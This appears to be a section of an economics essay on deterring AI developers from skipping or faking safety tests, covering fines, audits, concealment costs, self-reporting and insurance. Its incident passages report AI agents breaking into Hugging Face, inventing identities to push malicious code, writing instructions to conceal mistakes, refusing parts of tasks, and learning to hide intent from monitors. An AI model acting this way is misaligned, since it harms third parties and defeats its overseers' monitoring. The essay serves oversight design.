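People also need a reason to make the effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's finding that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A company may then reasonably choose a less reliable AI to keep its staff alert, or use the better one unsupervised and accept occasional failures. Oversight is cheaper if the AI fails in predictable places, because people can concentrate on those.

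Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. Suppose a worker receives R for each correct answer and can submit the AI's answer unchanged. Checking with effort e, between 0 and 1, catches an AI error with probability e and costs the worker e²/2. If the AI is wrong a fraction a of the time, effort raises the worker's expected pay by aRe, so the worker's best choice is e = aR. To get an effort of one-half, the employer must offer R = 5 when the AI errs 10% of the time and R = 50 when it errs 1% of the time. More complicated payment rules may slow the growth in required pay as AI errors become rarer, but Yin and colleagues show that no rule that bases pay only on accuracy can stop it.

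The cost of human checking therefore also rises with the stakes. If the tolerable error rate is L/s and the AI just meets it, R has to grow in proportion to the stakes. This result assumes that pay never falls below zero. An employer that could fine workers for missed errors would need larger fines as errors became rarer, but would collect them less often.

The employer can avoid this problem by planting wrong AI answers in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus for each one the worker corrects. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, the worker again chooses an effort of one-half, and the average bonus is 0.25 per task, however rarely the AI makes mistakes on its own. The cost of vigilance then no longer depends on the AI's error rate, which removes that part of the slope. Planting errors works only if workers cannot recognize them before deciding how hard to look,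 and convincing ones may be expensive to make when the real errors are subtle.

### How far automation can reduce the cost

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI itself will make compliance cheaper. Future systems could attack other models to find weaknesses, run safety evaluations and help explain how a model reaches its decisions. They could also track changes in the law, write transparency reports, train employees and correspond with regulators. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that forecasts of compliance costs can be too high even without such help. The Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era rule on power plant emissions, proved much cheaper to meet than first estimated, largely because the price of renewable energy fell.

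O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some rules should take effect only once automation has made compliance cheap. For example, a law could prohibit the unauthorized export of models that can help untrained people engineer pathogens. It would take effect once a tool could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with no more than 1% false positives and 1% false negatives. A rule like this limits the cost of classifying a model regardless of the stakes. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that it could come too late if models gain the dangerous abilities before the tool exists.

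Their central claim is that AI reduces the cost of any given level of assurance. But verification costs rise with the stakes because higher stakes call for more assurance. If a tool misses 1% of dangerous models, the expected loss per dangerous model is $10,000 when each would cause $1 million of harm, and $1 million when each would cause $100 million. To keep the expected loss at $10,000 in the second case, the tool would have to miss only one in 10,000, and automation would have to make that accuracy cheap too.

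The effect on enforcement depends on which part of the cost falls. The table shows this for the worked example under the fixed fine, which provides $5 million of deterrence.

| Change | Fixed cost | Cost per dollar at stake | Developer tests up to stakes of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | 5 cents | $80 million |
| Automating half the fixed work, such as reports and staff training | $500,000 | 5 cents | $90 million |
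| Sharing the fixed cost among ten releases | $100,000 | 5 cents | $98 million |
| Halving the price of a trial, or the number needed | $1 million | 2.5 cents | $160 million |
| Cutting the price of a trial by 90% | $1 million | 0.5 cents | $800 million |

Cutting the fixed cost lowers V but doesn't change its slope. Even eliminating the fixed cost would extend compliance only to stakes of $100 million. Cheaper trials reduce the slope, which makes a much larger difference.

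How much testing customers save by sharing one test depends on whether their failures are related. If a hundred customers use the same model and their failures are unrelated, each customer's share is a hundredth of the trials in one test. But if one flaw could affect all of them at once, the stakes are a hundred times larger. Keeping the total expected harm at L then takes a hundred times as many trials, so each customer's share is as large as if it had tested alone.

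Brundage and colleagues also expect automation and reused infrastructure to make audits cheaper, but they think rising stakes may justify spending the savings on more computing for the audit. If the price of a trial halves while the stakes double, the total cost stays the same. If the stakes triple instead, the total cost rises by half.

Cheap automated trials may also provide less information than their number suggests. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems checking other AI systems can share their blind spots. If automated trials cost a tenth as much but the developer needs ten times as many to get the same information, the developer saves nothing. If the tester and the tested model both overlook the same flaw, more trials by that tester will not find it.

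O'Keefe and Frazier accept that automation won't eliminate all compliance costs. Some tests require people by design, and a rule can impose a waiting period. Their example is a six-month ban on distributing the weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) of a developer's most advanced models. If such a ban held up sales worth $200,000 a day, the developer would lose about $36 million, no matter how cheap its tests were.

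## Why covering up need not cost more at higher stakes

A developer that tests honestly needs a hundred times as many clean trials when $100 million is at stake as when $1 million is. A developer that invents its results can fill 30,000 rows of a spreadsheet almost as easily as 300, and if the regulator asks only for a failure rate, the developer needs to change just one number. The effort of faking results depends on how much evidence there is to alter and how closely anyone will check it, not on how many people the system could hurt.

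The concealment cost K can therefore stay flat while the stakes grow. In the worked example with a fixed fine of $50 million and a 10% chance of detection, a constant K of $50,000 raises the crossing point only from $80 million to $81 million. If K rose by one cent for each dollar at stake, the crossing point would be $100 million. If it rose by five cents, as fast as the cost of testing, the developer would test whatever the stakes.

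### What it costs to hide something

Stanley (1995), in *Optimal Penalties for Concealment of Crime*, accepts that lying to the authorities usually costs almost nothing, but notes that a lie costs more if it needs forged paperwork. Leaving out a bad result costs even less, because the developer has nothing to forge.

Covering up takes further effort and money in organizations. *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties* (Parker, 2007) argues that getting around a legal prohibition always uses some resources, most obviously in organizations. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) describes how much trouble companies have destroying their own documents. Their main expense is getting employees to comply. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, dismissed some of its shredding staff to save money, and by June 2001 its Enron accountants had piles of paper that company policy required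 them to destroy. The chip company Rambus allegedly held an annual "shred day", at least once with pizza, beer and champagne. A company can also tell its staff to put nothing in writing, but people keep records because they need them to do their jobs.

These costs grow with the number of documents and people involved. If more dangerous AI systems take larger teams to build, K may rise with the stakes. But a model built by 500 people may have a safety test run by five, and only those five need to stay quiet. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of telling the regulator. The chance that the secret gets out is about 10% with five people and 64% with fifty, so the developer has good reason to keep the group small. Sanchirico says that systematic evidence on the cost of avoiding detection is hard to find, and his examples do not establish how that cost changes with the harm.

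### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust more thoroughly during the test than on the road. *Cover-ups* (Bloch and Kranton, 2022) mentions this as a case in which executives took one step after another to keep a secret. Once engineers have written such a program, copying it into another car costs almost nothing, but each additional car adds to the pollution.

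Suppose, to use invented figures, that a carmaker can write the program and keep it secret for $20 million, or meet the standard honestly for $300 a car. For 100,000 cars, meeting the standard costs $30 million, so an expected fine of $10 million is enough to deter cheating. For a million cars, meeting the standard costs $300 million, so the expected fine has to be $280 million. The expected fine has to grow 28-fold when the number of cars grows tenfold, because the cost of concealment stays the same.

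Hiding the software may become more expensive once outsiders start asking questions, because the company then has to explain away their measurements. That expense depends on how closely outsiders investigate, and it could be about the same for 100,000 cars as for a million. A larger fleet doesn't necessarily raise the chance of detection either. A road test of one car can expose the software in all of them, but someone has to run the test. An AI developer is in a similar position, because one false safety report can cover every copy of a model it sells.

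### How larger penalties encourage hiding

A flat K is only part of the problem, because violators also decide how much to spend on hiding. That weakens the case for pairing rare audits with heavy fines. In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, Malik (1990) lets offenders spend money to reduce their chance of being caught, and finds that the highest possible fine is then not always the best one. This is because a higher fine gives violators reason to spend more on hiding. In Sanchirico's example, reducing the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to a violator facing a $100,000 fine, and $2,000 if the fine doubles.

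Stanley makes the chance of detection depend on both the offender's hiding effort and the authorities' monitoring. A simple formula of this kind, for the developer, is

p = a e^(−c/m).

Here c is the amount the developer spends on hiding, and a is the chance of detection if it spends nothing. The regulator can raise a by auditing more. A larger m means hiding is harder. If m is $5 million, every $3.5 million or so spent on hiding halves the chance of detection.

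The developer chooses c to make its total cost, c + pF, as small as possible. It keeps spending until another dollar on hiding saves only a dollar of expected fine, which happens when pF has fallen to m. If aF is below m to begin with, hiding is not worth any money. Otherwise the developer spends m ln(aF/m) on hiding, and the deterrence is

D = m + m ln(aF/m).

The table applies this to the policy from the worked example in which the fine is 40% of the stakes and a is 20%. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

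| Stakes | Cost of the test | Fine | Spending on hiding | Chance of detection | Expected fine | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.0 | 16 | 0 | 20% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 80 | 5.0 | 32 | 1.2 | 15.6% | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 120 | 7.0 | 48 | 3.3 | 10.4% | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 11.0 | 80 | 5.8 | 6.3% | 5.0 | 10.8 |
| 400 | 21.0 | 160 | 9.3 | 3.1% | 5.0 | 14.3 |

This policy worked at all stakes above $33 million when the chance of detection was fixed at 20%, but it fails above about $192 million when the developer can lower that chance by hiding. Each further dollar of fine adds less deterrence than the last, because the chance of detection falls as the developer hides more. The expected fine stops rising at $5 million, however large the fine becomes, and any further deterrence comes from the money the developer spends on hiding. At stakes of $100 million, each additional dollar at stake adds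 five cents of deterrence, and at $200 million it adds only two and a half cents.

This result depends on the assumption that spending more on hiding always lowers the chance of detection. If no amount of spending could push that chance below 12.5%, the same fine would add at least five cents of deterrence for each dollar at stake, and the developer would keep testing however high the stakes rose. An audit that the developer cannot defeat by spending more is therefore especially valuable when the stakes are high.

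Hiding can also be a one-time expense, like Volkswagen's program. Suppose a $2 million tool reduces the chance of detection from 10% to 1%. With a fine of $20 million, the developer does not buy the tool, and the expected fine is $2 million. With a fine of $30 million, the developer buys it, and the expected fine drops to $300,000. The higher fine still leaves the developer worse off, at a total cost of $2.3 million, but most of that is wasted on the tool. Stanley reports from a companion paper that raising a sanction can reduce the expected sanction in this way. It can even lead to more crime, because an offender that already owns the tool risks little by using it again.

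Training may produce a similar response in AI systems. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of AI incidents that draws on criminology, cites an experiment in which penalizing a model's visible "bad thoughts" taught it to hide its intent while it kept misbehaving.

### Punishing a cover-up or making it harder

Stanley proposes setting penalties so that developers never save money by hiding violations. In the example of the $2 million tool, a developer that hides its violation faces a total cost of $2.3 million. If the regulator set the fine slightly below $23 million for violations without the tool and kept it at $30 million for violations with it, the developer would no longer waste $2 million on the tool, and deterrence would be almost unchanged.

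The proposal works only if the regulator can tell, after catching a violator, how much it hid. In Stanley's example, a police officer can see the radar detector on a speeding driver's dashboard. A burglar's quiet shoes are harder to punish, because the police may never know that the burglar wore them, and most people who own such shoes are not burglars.

Sanchirico expects a penalty for shredding documents to give a company a reason to conceal the shredding, and a penalty for that to give it a reason to conceal the concealment. To deter every layer, the penalty would have to increase with each one, but a court can hardly tell the third layer from the second. He would keep penalties for obstruction but rely more on methods of investigation that make each dollar spent on hiding less effective. For instance, investigators can use notes while denying them to the people they question, which makes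 it harder to keep an invented story consistent. They can also give employees a reason to keep secret copies of documents by offering leniency in exchange for them.

In the formula, such methods raise m. At stakes of $200 million, doubling m to $10 million raises deterrence from $10.8 million to $14.7 million and cuts the developer's spending on hiding from $5.8 million to $4.7 million. To get the same deterrence by raising the fine instead, the regulator would have to increase it from $80 million to about $174 million, and the developer would spend more on hiding.

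Sanchirico warns that making concealment harder can also lead violators to try harder. With a $320 million fine, doubling m would raise spending on concealment from $12.7 million to $18.6 million. Deterrence would still increase, but those who broke the rule anyway would waste more money.

### How one successful cover-up encourages another

Bloch and Kranton model an organization that can cover up a crime repeatedly. An executive has learned that an employee is breaking the law. The executive can fire and report the employee, paying a relatively small penalty, or say nothing and keep the employee, whose value to the organization only the executive knows. If nobody reports a crime, a prosecutor decides whether to investigate. If the investigation fails, or the prosecutor does not start one, the executive faces the same choice in the next period, with a new prosecutor. In this model, covering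 up takes no effort beyond staying silent, however serious the crime.

The prosecutor gains 1 from exposing a crime and investigates if the cost is below σγ, where σ is the chance that an investigation exposes a crime that exists and γ is the prosecutor's belief that there is one. In a simulation, Bloch and Kranton set σ at 90% and the initial belief at 70%, with investigation costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If executives cover up crimes half the time, there is a 54% chance that a silent organization is hiding one, and the prosecutor investigates 48% of the time. If they cover up crimes a fifth of the time, those figures fall to 32% and 29%.

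Self-policing and outside investigation are substitutes. A tougher penalty persuades executives to report more crimes, which makes silence less suspicious, so prosecutors investigate less. This drop in investigation weakens the penalty's effect.

A failed investigation has a stronger effect. When half of executives cover up, it reduces the prosecutor's suspicion from 54% to 10%. If half of them cover up again in the next period, continued silence reduces suspicion further, to about 5.5%. The chance of a second investigation is only about 5% in this case, so an executive who has survived one investigation has little reason to fear another.

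With only two periods, Bloch and Kranton cannot determine whether cover-ups become more common, because the executive has no future to protect in the second period and may also face a higher penalty. They report that the incentive to cover up keeps growing when the number of periods is unlimited and conditions don't change. The published version, *Cover-Ups* (2024), also concludes that successful cover-ups increase the incentive to cover up.

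The timing of penalties matters too. In Bloch and Kranton's simulation, raising the first-period penalty from 0 to 0.5 lowers the chance of stopping the offender within two periods from 66% to 64%. Raising the second-period penalty from nearly 0 to 0.5 increases that chance from 62% to 64%. The effects are small and depend on the chosen values, but they favour penalties that grow with the length of the cover-up, unless stopping the offender early matters most.

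The prosecutor in this model gains as much from exposing a minor crime as a serious one. A regulator that audits a developer's successive models could behave the same way, becoming less suspicious after each clean audit even as the models become more dangerous. In the example, suspicion falls about tenfold between the first decision to investigate and the second. To keep investigating as often, the regulator would have to value the second discovery about ten times as much as the first.

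### When harm exposes the violation

Large harms are difficult to hide because they leave victims who complain, witnesses who talk and damage that investigators can examine. The chance of detection may therefore rise with the stakes even if the regulator does nothing. If it rose by one percentage point for every extra $10 million at stake, a fixed fine of $50 million would deter more as the stakes grew, with the expected fine rising by five cents for each extra dollar. That would match the rise in the cost of testing until detection became certain.

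For example, Lemieux and Abouzeid recount how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between July 10 and 12, 2026. Hugging Face had records of the attack and announced it within a week, on July 16, without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so the next day.

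But harm can expose a skipped test only if the harm occurs. Suppose skipping one test creates a 10% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and skipping another creates a 0.1% chance of causing $1 billion. The expected harm is $1 million in both cases. Even if investigators always trace the damage back to the skipped test, the chance of detection through the harm alone is 10% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. To make the expected fine $1 million, the fine would have to be $10 million in the first case and $1 billion in the second. When larger harms are rarer, deterrence that relies on the harm to expose the skipped test weakens as the possible loss grows.

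Near misses leave even less evidence to find. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran tests in which one agent invented several identities to persuade a software volunteer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, so there was no damage to investigate, and the public learned of the attempt from the institute's report. Transluce, an independent laboratory, found in public records that agents had tried and failed three times in May and June to break into public data providers, and it traced similar behaviour back to March. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that this moved the earliest known activity back two months, to before any incident a developer had disclosed.

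Sometimes there are victims but nobody agrees on the cause. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) describes doctors at an English hospital who raised the alarm about a rise in deaths among newborns. Executives sent them to mediation with the nurse they had reported and made them apologize to her in writing.

Ercole's model of the National Health Service assumes that outsiders can verify catastrophic violations directly and that managers dismiss trivial reports. Between these extremes, managers judge a report by whether other staff support it. Staff who do so expose their own conduct to investigation, so witnesses may stay silent even when they believe the report. Legal protection for the whistleblower doesn't remove the risk to witnesses.

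Threatening managers with liability does little to deter them from ignoring a report if they are unlikely to be found out. Suppose the liability is £10 million, the chance of exposure is 10%, exposure takes five years, and managers discount future losses by 10% a year. The threat is then equivalent to losing about £590,000 today. In Ercole's model, short tenure weakens the threat further, because managers care less about what emerges after they leave.

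### Monitoring gaps at AI laboratories

AI laboratories do not always see what their own systems do. Lemieux and Abouzeid examined 18 incidents made public between February and September 2026, relying heavily on the companies' own reports. The sample contains only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is.

OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of the reported cases. In one of those cases, models wrote instructions to conceal mistakes, and a monitor caught this six weeks later. When Anthropic first searched its transcripts, it missed one of four incidents in which its models had reached real computer systems. Its monitoring also does not cover all internal use. In an Anthropic experiment, an agent declined part of its task and other agents did the same after reading its notes, but staff did not notice for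 three days.

A monitor that checks a fifth of samples can still catch repeated violations. If it recognizes every violation it sees, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten independent violations. But its chance of catching a single violation is only 20%, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

These gaps make violations easier to hide, because a company that never recorded a violation has no record to destroy, but none of them shows that a laboratory hid anything. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that even when a record exists, the company that runs the agent controls it, decides how to label the incident and chooses when to disclose it. Anthropic's July report described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning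 had been biased towards that view, which changed the explanation of the incidents but not the facts about which models had acted.

Records that a developer cannot alter make concealment harder. The AI Security Institute kept its own record of 122 test runs, including the 112 in which it found no unsanctioned action. Transluce worked from public traces that OpenAI did not control. To hide such evidence, a developer would have to corrupt whoever kept it or falsify it before it left the company.

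For K to rise with the stakes, the amount of evidence a developer must falsify has to rise too. A regulator could require a full transcript of every trial instead of a failure rate. If a convincing fake transcript cost about $33, the number of trials calculated earlier would make K rise by one cent per dollar at stake, and the fixed $50 million fine would work for stakes up to $100 million instead of $80 million. A developer with a good language model might produce fake transcripts for much less than $33 each, unless an outsider recorded the trials as they happened.

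## Raising sanctions with harm, and where they stop

If hiding a skipped test stays easy as the stakes rise, most deterrence must come from the expected sanction, pF. The case for raising the fine before adding audits, which Polinsky and Shavell credit to Becker, is that a fine costs society almost nothing. It moves money from the developer to the state, while an audit uses inspectors' time. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 releases a year, audits ten of them at $500,000 each, and finds every skipped test in those ten. Auditing twenty would double the expected fine but cost another $5 million a year. Doubling the fine would have the same effect and cost nothing as long as developers obey.

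### Paying for the harm or only for the test

The textbook fine is the harm divided by the chance of detection. This makes the expected fine equal to the harm, so people commit the act only if they gain more from it than others lose. Polinsky and Shavell would add the authorities' cost of imposing the fine, so a $4,000 fine that costs $500 to impose should be $4,500.

A smaller fine is enough if the regulator only wants the developer to run its test. In the worked example, the test costs $1 million plus five cents per dollar at stake. As before, the test removes a 10% chance of the harm, and the chance of detection is 20%. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

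| Stakes | Cost of the test | Expected harm from skipping it | Fine that covers the harm | Smallest fine that makes testing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 6 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| 180 | 10 | 18 | 90 | 50 |
| 500 | 26 | 50 | 250 | 130 |

When the stakes exceed $20 million, the fine that covers the harm is larger than the fine needed to induce testing, and the gap widens as the stakes rise. If the law caps fines at $50 million, the regulator can make developers pay for the full expected harm only up to stakes of $100 million, but it can still induce testing up to stakes of $180 million.

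To set the smaller fine, the regulator has to know what the test costs. Suppose the stakes are $100 million and one developer's test costs $8 million instead of $6 million. A $30 million fine has an expected cost of $6 million, so this developer skips a test that would have prevented $10 million of expected harm. It would run the test if the fine were $50 million. A developer whose test cost $12 million would still skip it, but that test would cost more than the harm it prevents.

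Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubts that the law should give offenders credit for their gains in this way. He asks what evidence there is that society values a murderer's pleasure in murder. This objection is weaker for a skipped test, because the specialists and computing time that the developer saves can be used elsewhere. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, treats "punishment equal to the damage" and "enough punishment to deter" as special cases of a single rule, that the punishment should equal the net cost to society of weakening it just enough to cause one more crime. Any money that weaker punishment saves on enforcement, for example, reduces that net cost.

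Neither fine in the table makes the developer pay for the harm that remains after a proper test. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people who pay only when they fall below a standard do too much of the risky activity. For example, careful drivers drive too many miles. If a tested model is still expected to cause $3 million of harm but would earn the developer $2 million, the developer will release it. Making the developer liable for all harm would stop the release, provided the developer could pay.

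### The sanction ceiling

Legal caps are the most visible limit on a fine. *The Economics of Corporate Liability and Enforcement* (Auriol, Hjelmeng and Søreide, 2021) cites the European Union's competition rules, which limit a fine to 10% of a firm's turnover in the previous year. Under such a rule, a developer with a turnover of $500 million would pay at most $50 million, whether its model could do $100 million of harm or $10 billion. AI laws also have caps. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), many US states also cap punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, and damages for non-economic harm such as pain. Some states also give companies a defence if their products complied with federal standards.

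A developer also cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call someone "judgment-proof" if their assets would not cover the damages a court might award. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis of this problem to start-ups that sell AI legal advice. A small company can serve thousands of people at little cost, so one systematic error can cause losses far beyond its assets. If 10,000 users each lost $1,000 and the company had $2 million, it could pay only a fifth of the $10 million lost. The owners would not bear any loss above $2 million, so they would have no financial reason to prevent it. Many providers also limit their liability in their terms of service.

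A third obstacle, in private contracts, is that courts may refuse to enforce a penalty they consider excessive. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, English courts have asked whether a penalty is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) studies how this limit affects an AI provider that promises to pay a client if its work fails. If the client can prove only 40% of failures, the promised payment has to be 2.5 times the loss to compensate the client on average. But the provider may lack the capital to pay that much, or the court may not enforce it. If the court enforces payments only up to twice the loss, the client is fully compensated on average only when it can prove at least half of all failures. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calibrated the model's values instead of estimating them from data.

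Suppose that, for any of these reasons, the developer can lose at most $50 million. The table shows how far a fine of that size deters it, and what would change if the limit were $100 million.

| Chance of detection | Developer tests up to stakes of, with a $50 million ceiling | Developer tests up to stakes of, with a $100 million ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 million | $180 million |
| 20% | $180 million | $380 million |
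| 52% | $500 million | $1.02 billion |
| 100% | $980 million | $1.98 billion |

If fines are capped at $50 million, every extra $10 million at stake raises the required detection rate by one percentage point, up to the $980 million limit calculated earlier. When $500 million is at stake, the regulator has to catch more than half of all violators. The minimum detection rate is the gain from the violation divided by the largest possible fine, and Auriol and colleagues derive the same formula for bribery, cartels and money laundering. They think governments will often be unable to reach this rate because governments are bad at monitoring firms from outside.

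The state is less likely to reach the ceiling on sanctions if it penalizes a risky act rather than the harm that results. Polinsky and Shavell describe a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. The state could deter the company with an expected penalty of $1 million for using the tank, or of $10 million if it ruptures. The company may be able to pay the first but not the second.

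The same applies to the developer, which has $50 million to lose. If skipping the test creates a 10% chance of harm, liability has an expected cost of at most $5 million, even if courts always trace the harm to the skipped test. With a 20% chance of detection, a $50 million fine for skipping the test has an expected cost of $10 million. If the regulator relies on both, and harm and detection are independent, the developer has a 28% chance of losing its $50 million and will test when the stakes are at most $260 million.

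The ceiling also changes the advice to set every fine as high as possible. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a roadside police officer, who may notice littering as well as speeding. They conclude that when the same enforcement effort uncovers violations of all sizes, only the most harmful ones should carry the maximum fine. Suppose the regulator in the worked example needs a 52% chance of detection for its most dangerous models and audits all models equally. It can then deter violations at stakes of $20 million with a fine of less than $4 million.

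### When a violator has nothing more to lose

Marginal deterrence fails when a lesser offence already carries the maximum penalty. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000.

Suppose a model has stakes of $300 million, so that the full test costs $16 million, and the developer could run a shortened test for $6 million. The chance of detection is 20%. If skipping the test and shortening it both carry the maximum fine of $50 million, skipping costs the developer an expected $10 million, while shortening costs $6 million plus the same expected fine, so the developer skips the test. If the fine for shortening were $10 million, the expected cost of shortening would be only $8 million, and the developer would run the shortened test rather than none.

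The lower fine can lead developers of other models to shorten tests they would otherwise run in full. For a model with stakes of $100 million, the full test costs $6 million, and a shortened one might cost $2 million. Under the maximum fine, the developer would run the full test. Under the $10 million fine, shortening the test costs $4 million in total, so the developer would shorten it. Polinsky and Shavell warn more generally that, to make penalties rise steeply enough, the state may have to set the lowest ones so low that they no longer deter. In this example, the regulator could avoid the problem by offering the lower fine only where the maximum fine is too small to secure a full test.

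A developer can also make a violation worse by covering it up. If skipping a test already carries the maximum fine, falsifying the records adds nothing to the penalty and makes detection less likely. A regulator can instead set three penalties: Stanley's higher penalty for hidden violations, a lower one for reported violations, and an ordinary one for violations that are neither hidden nor reported. In the table below, falsifying the records costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of detection from 20% to 10%.

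| After skipping the test, the developer | Cost with a fine of $50 million in every case | Fine under graded penalties | Cost under graded penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the violation | $50 million | $4.9 million | $4.9 million |
| Leaves its records as they are | $10 million | $25 million | $5 million |
| Falsifies its records | $5.05 million | $50 million | $5.05 million |

A developer that skips the test falsifies its records under a single fine but reports the violation under graded penalties. Graded penalties deter skipping only slightly less. The developer's cheapest option after a violation costs $4.9 million instead of $5.05 million, and it runs the test up to stakes of $78 million instead of $81 million. This assumes that the developer keeps the money it saved by skipping the test. If the regulator also orders it to run the test, reporting becomes more expensive, and the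 fine for reporting has to be lower for the developer to still report.

The reduction for reporting comes from work by Kaplow and Shavell in 1994. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate it with a $1,000 fine and a 10% chance of detection, so violators who stay silent pay $100 on average. A fine of $95 or $99 for self-reporting is enough to bring them forward, and the state no longer has to find them and prove what they did. Violators who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a small, certain fine instead of taking a small chance of a large one.

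Auriol and colleagues study the same three penalties and find that reporting discounts cannot replace independent detection. A firm reports only if the reduced fine is no larger than the fine for hiding multiplied by the chance that the government finds out. If that chance is zero, the firm has no reason to report or even to look for violations by its staff. Whatever discount the regulator sets, the greatest possible deterrence is still the chance of detection multiplied by the largest possible fine.

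The number of firms applying for leniency in EU cartel cases fell from 46 in 2014 to 24 in 2016, and in Germany it fell from 37 in 2017 to 16 in 2019. Auriol and colleagues suggest that European authorities may rely too heavily on these applications, although there could also have been fewer cartels to report. In their review of 50 corporate misconduct cases from five European countries, the penalty reduction for reporting was easier to predict in competition cases than in bribery or money-laundering cases. Firms have little reason to come forward if they cannot predict the reduction.

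Sometimes an employee skips the test and the company tolerates it. *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime* (Angelucci and Han, 2015) models an employee who gains from a harmful act, such as ignoring a time-consuming safety rule, and an employer who can either write a contract that prevents the act or tolerate it. In the model, the employer should receive a partial reduction in its penalty when the employee confesses before an accident. The reduction encourages employers who tolerate violations to let their staff report them, but employers still face a penalty for tolerating violations because the reduction is only partial.

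An employee who confesses should face a smaller penalty than the expected penalty for staying silent, and no penalty if the employee is risk neutral. This makes the violation more tempting to the employee, but it also makes it harder for the employer and employee to coordinate, so deterrence increases overall without more audits. An employer that monitors its staff and reports a violation should get a partial reduction in its penalty, while the employee receives the full penalty. Angelucci and Han note that actual schemes often do the opposite, shielding employees when the company reports and rarely offering employees a scheme of their own.

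### What severe penalties cost

Wrongful fines weaken deterrence, as the earlier condition showed, and they become harder to bear as fines rise. Suppose the regulator fines 20% of violators and, by mistake, 2% of developers that ran their test. If the test costs $9 million, the smallest fine that deters is $50 million, and an honest developer loses an average of $1 million to wrongful fines. If the regulator saves money by auditing a tenth as often, the two rates fall to 2% and 0.2%, and the fine has to rise to $500 million. The honest developer's average loss is still $1 million, but it now comes from a one-in-500 chance of losing $500 million, which could bankrupt it. A developer that dislikes risk may prefer not to release the model at all. Polinsky and Shavell therefore see wrongful fines as a reason for lower penalties, especially because people who obey a law often far outnumber those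 who break it. Honest parties may also spend too much on precautions to avoid looking guilty.

*BE-CTDE* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that put down deposits, contains a compact version of this problem. An agent loses its deposit, s, when a monitor flags it, and otherwise earns b. If the monitor flags cheating agents with probability p_D and honest ones with probability p_H, and b is the same for both, cheating does not pay when the gain from it is less than

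(p_D − p_H)(s + b).

With a deposit of $8,000, earnings of $2,000, and flag rates of 30% for cheating agents and 5% for honest ones, this amount is $2,500. If the monitor becomes less accurate and flags 15% of honest agents, it falls to $1,500. Raising it back to $2,500 would require a deposit of about $14,700. Honest agents would then lose an average of $2,200 of their deposits instead of $400, so a better monitor might be worth paying for.

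Courts may also hesitate to impose a severe penalty. James Andreoni's 1991 paper *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* addresses this problem. If judges demand stronger evidence before imposing a larger fine, the chance of conviction falls as the fine rises. Suppose a $50 million fine comes with a 20% chance of detection and conviction, so the expected fine is $10 million. Doubling the fine leaves the expected fine unchanged if that chance falls to 10%, and lowers it to $8 million if the chance falls to 8%. A higher fine increases deterrence only if the expected fine also rises.

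Large fines can also weaken competition. In Auriol and colleagues' model of a cartel, the firm that reports first pays nothing while its rivals pay the full fine, and some of them go bankrupt, leaving fewer firms and higher prices. A developer that reports its own skipped test would not bankrupt its rivals this way, because they took no part in the violation. But if there are only four developers, a fine that puts one out of business would still leave only three to compete.

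### Insurance for losses the developer cannot pay

Compulsory insurance can make a developer take account of losses larger than its assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums bring expected losses forward and spread them over time. The developer has no more assets at risk than before, but it pays higher annual premiums if it is careless. The insurance has to be compulsory because a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to buy cover against it. Evidence from environmental liability suggests that firms without enough assets to pay damages take less care, and that mandatory insurance can improve results. Another option is to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets before they can operate.

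Suppose a developer with $50 million wants to release a model with stakes of $500 million. Skipping the test adds $50 million of expected harm. An insurer that covered all the harm, and knew whether the developer had run the test, would charge $50 million more for the untested model. The test costs $26 million, so the developer would run it.

This works only if the insurer knows about the test. If the insurer relies on the developer's own report, the developer can fake the results and pay the lower premium, so the insurer needs audits for the same reason the regulator did. But the insurer has a direct financial reason to audit well, because it pays for the losses.

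In *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) describes several ways to cheat such a policy. One is to divide the risk among several companies. If an insurer charges $1 million for $10 million of exposure and $4 million for $20 million, an operator could set up two companies with $10 million each and pay $2 million in total. Chen proposes charging for the combined exposure of all companies under common control. An operator could also insure a reliable model and deploy a worse one, so Chen proposes a schedule of penalties under which an operator is never better off misreporting its model.

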